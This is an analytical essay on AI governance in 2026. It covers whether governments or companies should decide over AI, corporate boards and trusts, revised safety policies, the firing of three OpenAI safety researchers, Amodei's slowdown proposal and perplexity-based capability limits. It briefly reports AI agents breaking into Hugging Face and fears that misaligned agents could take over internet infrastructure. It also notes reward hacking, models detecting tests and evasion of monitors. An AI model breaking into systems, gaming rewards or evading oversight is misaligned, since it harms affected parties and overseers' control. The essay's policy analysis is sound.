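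In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect major economic and social effects to take decades and people and organisations to stay in control. On this view, even with an extremely capable model, Cotra's company would still need factories, permits, customers and the cooperation of people who work at human speed, so the government would have time to respond. The evidence so far mostly fits, since even Todd, who expected rapid progress, finds no large effects yet on economic output or employment.

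The argument from institutional delay applies less well to hacking. An attacker needs no permit or clinical trial, and Mythos became a national security problem within weeks of its announcement. Delay also slows governments, and if a rule takes two years to write and staff, it holds back the regulator at least as much as the company. The argument is therefore more reassuring about powers that depend on others adopting AI, such as running an economy, than about powers that a few people can use from a data centre.

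### From a scenario to a decision

Officials can use scenarios to find out what a policy depends on, as CFG suggests. If progress is slow, the 30-day review of new models delays a product by a month and may catch a few flaws. If a company can do the most damage with a model it never releases, a review before release may come too late or never happen. Buying military AI from several suppliers helps in both scenarios. Fist and colleagues chose their recommendations partly on this basis, requiring each to be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.

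A scenario is poor evidence of how likely its events are. Detail makes a scenario more convincing but also gives it more ways to be wrong. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Most published scenarios have many more than five steps.

Forecasts do come with probabilities, and AI has made them much cheaper to produce. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a leading forecasting contest that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But officials mostly need to know what will happen if they do something, such as how much sooner Chinese developers will catch up if Commerce bans foreigners from using a model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional questions among the field's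 remaining challenges. They are harder to score because only one of the two choices is ever made. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be a bigger problem than making them accurate.

There is little public evidence that a scenario or exercise has changed an important decision about AI. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it affected policy, and the administration kept its light approach for most of another year. Press accounts attribute its change of course in 2026 to Mythos, and the Fable order to Amazon's findings. Exercises may have influenced officials who took part and never said so, since governments seldom publish such information.

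Pavel and colleagues recommended wargames. If officials had used them to rehearse their response to a weakness in a model already on the market, they might have had a narrower remedy ready than a ban on nearly every foreigner.

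## Ethical responsibility: who may decide, and how each side has behaved

The Commerce Department might have learned from a wargame to use its power over Fable more carefully, but the exercise could not have shown whether the department or Anthropic was entitled to that power.

### Altman's question

The weekend after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Sam Altman took questions on X about OpenAI's own military deal. He also asked the public whether elected governments or unelected private companies should have more power over advanced AI. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that the leaders of private companies should not have as much power as an elected government. According to TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’*, he wanted the democratic process, "not me, and not the CEO of some other lab", to settle the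 most important national security decisions.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* that a company exists to sell products and earn returns for investors, while a democratic state exists to serve everyone in it and has to answer to them.

But Altman made an exception to his own rule. According to Semafor, he pledged that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. American courts decide what violates the Constitution, so Altman was reserving a right to refuse based on his own reading of it. Amodei had claimed much the same right, and they seem to have disagreed mainly about whether to insist on it in the contract.

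Altman's answer works badly if the government is abusive. Suppose officials use AI to track opposition campaigners under a secret interpretation of the law. Winning an election did not make this use of their office legitimate, and the tracking could help them win the next one. Voters may be unable to correct that kind of abuse, so it helps if the people who would have to supply the tools can refuse. Davidson and colleagues made a similar point about soldiers and officials.

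Letting companies decide also fails when a company is abusive. If Musk did order the Starlink shutdown at Kherson, the Ukrainian soldiers who lost their connection could not vote on the decision, appeal it or switch to another supplier. A company's staff can resign and its customers can leave if they have somewhere to go. Otherwise, usually only a state is strong enough to stop the company.

Refusing to take part is easier to justify than deciding for everyone. When Anthropic refused to supply autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still ask OpenAI. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, the same refusal would have worked as a veto over military policy. Electricity companies generally can't cut off customers over their politics, since those customers can't buy power elsewhere. A similar duty to supply would make more sense for AI as a model became harder to replace.

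The question in the headline of Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* raises another difficulty, because most of OpenAI's users worldwide cannot vote in American elections. Barkett observes that Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays present people in poorer countries as beneficiaries of AI, but that these people had no part in deciding what the future should look like. Moving a decision from an AI company to the US government would still leave a user in Nairobi without a say in it.

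Wroe thinks the Pentagon's position (companies make AI, the government decides how to use it) is defensible today for military uses under civilian oversight. He doubts it will work once AI is used throughout civil life, and expects closer partnerships between companies and governments. Bremmer worried that in such partnerships a merged elite would face fewer checks than either side does alone. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) instead propose checks and balances among four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI systems. They borrow from the separation of powers and federalism, and acknowledge that their design presupposes a liberal democracy. Treating AI systems as actors is debatable, but an advantage of the approach is that it does not require trusting either Altman or the president.

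### Who can overrule a chief executive

OpenAI and Anthropic each have an internal body that is supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. Under the restructuring OpenAI announced in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the business and could appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

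OpenAI's nonprofit has used its greatest power, the power to fire the chief executive, once. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The staff and Microsoft were able to reverse a decision that the board had the authority to make. At the time of the 2025 restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business, so if the foundation had overruled the business, its directors would mostly have been overruling themselves.

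The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. But according to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has chosen directors, including Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it isn't known to have overruled management on a release. That could mean the trustees agreed with management each time, objected in private, or are weak.

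Anthropic's stock market listing will make the trust's job harder. The company raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and its new shareholders presumably want a return. However, the company warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

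### Promises that companies can rewrite

Published safety policies have proved easy to change. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

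The companies' defence is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead and the public is no safer. That may be true, but the original promises were meant for times when stopping would set a company back, and a promise that lapses when rivals press ahead gives little protection then.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to another weakness. He says Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy. California can hold the company to that framework, but any stricter promise in the scaling policy remains voluntary.

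Microsoft is drafting rules for the models themselves. Its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

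The code deals with AI that escapes human control but does less about people who misuse their control. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman warned in September that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power concentrated in one person or company. A model that always obeys an authorised person makes loss of control less likely, but it could make concentration of power more likely, depending on who authorises that person.

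### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can sometimes see that a company is breaking its promises before outsiders can. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

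The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company can reasonably expect staff to protect some secrets even from an evaluator it works with, and a researcher might break such a rule because the approved channel was too slow or too narrow. To choose between them, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and know how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rule for reasons unrelated to safety.

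Whatever OpenAI's motive, an employee worried about a model now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, was about talking to METR. The law offers limited help. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but does not mention private evaluators such as METR.

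Press coverage has sometimes worked better. In 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Some people leave and say why. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with helping to make safety concerns mainstream by September 2026.

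### Amodei's call to slow down

That month Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. The first reason given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is that AI has been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer, which has drastically sped up progress. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

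He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two would be well spent. His plan had three steps: external evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

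Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's endorsement was three words long. It contained no commitment. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning but is wary of its source. Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares based on a claimed $30 trillion market. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps every competitor in its current position. Amodei's motives matter less if somebody else sets the limits and checks compliance, which is roughly what he later proposed.

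### Two proposals in one day

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would include: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and thresholds that a model could pass only with matching progress on safety. The speed limit would bar a company, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could block releases, training and internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Their powers would therefore cover internal models that the June order's pre-release review could miss.

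Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would allow those limits to change as safety methods improve. They also want proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each threshold. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they think society should decide how much smarter than people AI should become. But as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, so it isn't clear how society would make that decision.

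Neither proposal gives a value for a capability threshold. Amodei would leave the values to a qualified agency such as CAISI, which would need a much larger budget to set them well.

### What a limit would measure

OpenAI favours a yardstick called perplexity, together with other tests. A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability pᵢ, its average loss over N tokens is

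L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, so a limit would forbid models from scoring below a certain value.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures even though they might help competitors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

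Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's broad internal index of ability. The figures for OpenAI's older models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. Anthropic's larger recent models did slightly better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, so limiting pretraining might restrict the better-behaved models. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes those results harder to interpret.

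In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. They note that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

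Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's ability after all training, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up research. A combined measure would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into law, and a company could argue about how to weigh the results.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. That number is the threshold in China's draft export rules and California's SB 53. A law that relied on that threshold alone would miss most of the models one of the two leading developers released that year, though perhaps not its largest ones.

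### What would bind the companies

At present, Anthropic's limits are mostly voluntary. It has put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to impose on everyone. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

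*Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Anthropic kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7% on the day the training delay made headlines. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is better evidence of restraint. Amodei said the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result.

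Now that Anthropic has gone public, it can face lawsuits and penalties if it misleads investors about the training delay mentioned in its prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that some delay probably happened. But securities law would still let Anthropic end the delay at any time, as long as it did not mislead anyone about it.

Competitors can also influence each other. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, rivals become interested in that practice. For example, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators and OpenAI followed within days, while Anthropic published its loss curve after OpenAI had published one. But OpenAI then gave its evaluators narrower access than Anthropic did, which suggests that rivals copy the announcement of a practice more readily than the practice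 itself. Mowshowitz adds that a company must stay near the front to set an example, and so speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

A joint agreement would go further, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Because legislation takes time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards while Congress works on a law, but he says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

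Amodei's terms for that law are some evidence of sincerity. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and says that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. Karp had suggested, as Il Foglio reported, that AI companies were inviting the government in to escape their legal liabilities, but Amodei's proposal would leave Anthropic's liability unchanged.

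Others want Congress to go further. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Representative Greg Casar replied, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the benefits of AI are large. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The company has not said what evidence would require it to reach that conclusion, and its promise would be binding only if an outside body had the power to make that judgment.

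### The government's conduct

Critics accuse the Trump administration of secrecy, retaliation and favouritism. Keeping the hacking tests secret may keep useful information from attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the review framework's deadlines or any right of appeal. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed about the retaliation charge, and the administration still says that the company had refused the Pentagon's terms.

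Favouritism is harder to establish. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump in 2025, and OpenAI won the Pentagon's business within hours of Anthropic losing it. In June 2026, Il Foglio reports, Hegseth appointed the investor Marc Andreessen to a Pentagon advisory board. Andreessen was then helping to fund the industry's campaign for light regulation. The Pentagon could say that OpenAI accepted terms Anthropic had refused, and that it needs advisers who understand technology. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, which would be surprising if it were simply trading favours for money. However, it negotiated with OpenAI before the model's launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order on a Friday evening.

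Anthropic's lawsuit revealed officials' emails and memos. OpenAI's three former researchers might obtain similar records if they sued, but employment disputes often end in private settlements. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a partial remedy for corporate secrecy by proposing regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These figures would be useful, but a company would still choose what to count unless a law or an outside evaluator specified it.

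### Whom the public trusts

Opinion polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but they show less clearly whom Americans want in charge of it. AP-NORC asked about the speed of development in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a Quinnipiac question about human survival. The Pew Research Center asked about trust more directly in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

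| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, published October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Americans, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
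| Pew | The same | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% little or none |
| Pew | The same | Whether US regulation will go too far or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want officials to license it, companies to slow down voluntarily or Congress to ban the most advanced kinds. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results are therefore poor evidence of support for state control. Pew's results are better evidence, and they suggest that many people want stricter rules from a government they doubt can write them. The three-point gap between distrust of companies and distrust of government is too small to be good evidence of a preference for either.

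The European Union has fewer frontier AI developers than the United States or China, but in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries it was the most trusted of the three to regulate AI effectively. The median share of adults who trusted it to do so was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Unlike Altman's, none of these questions required people to choose between a government and a company. Pew interviewed Americans about 18 months before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and that dispute could have lowered trust in government or companies.
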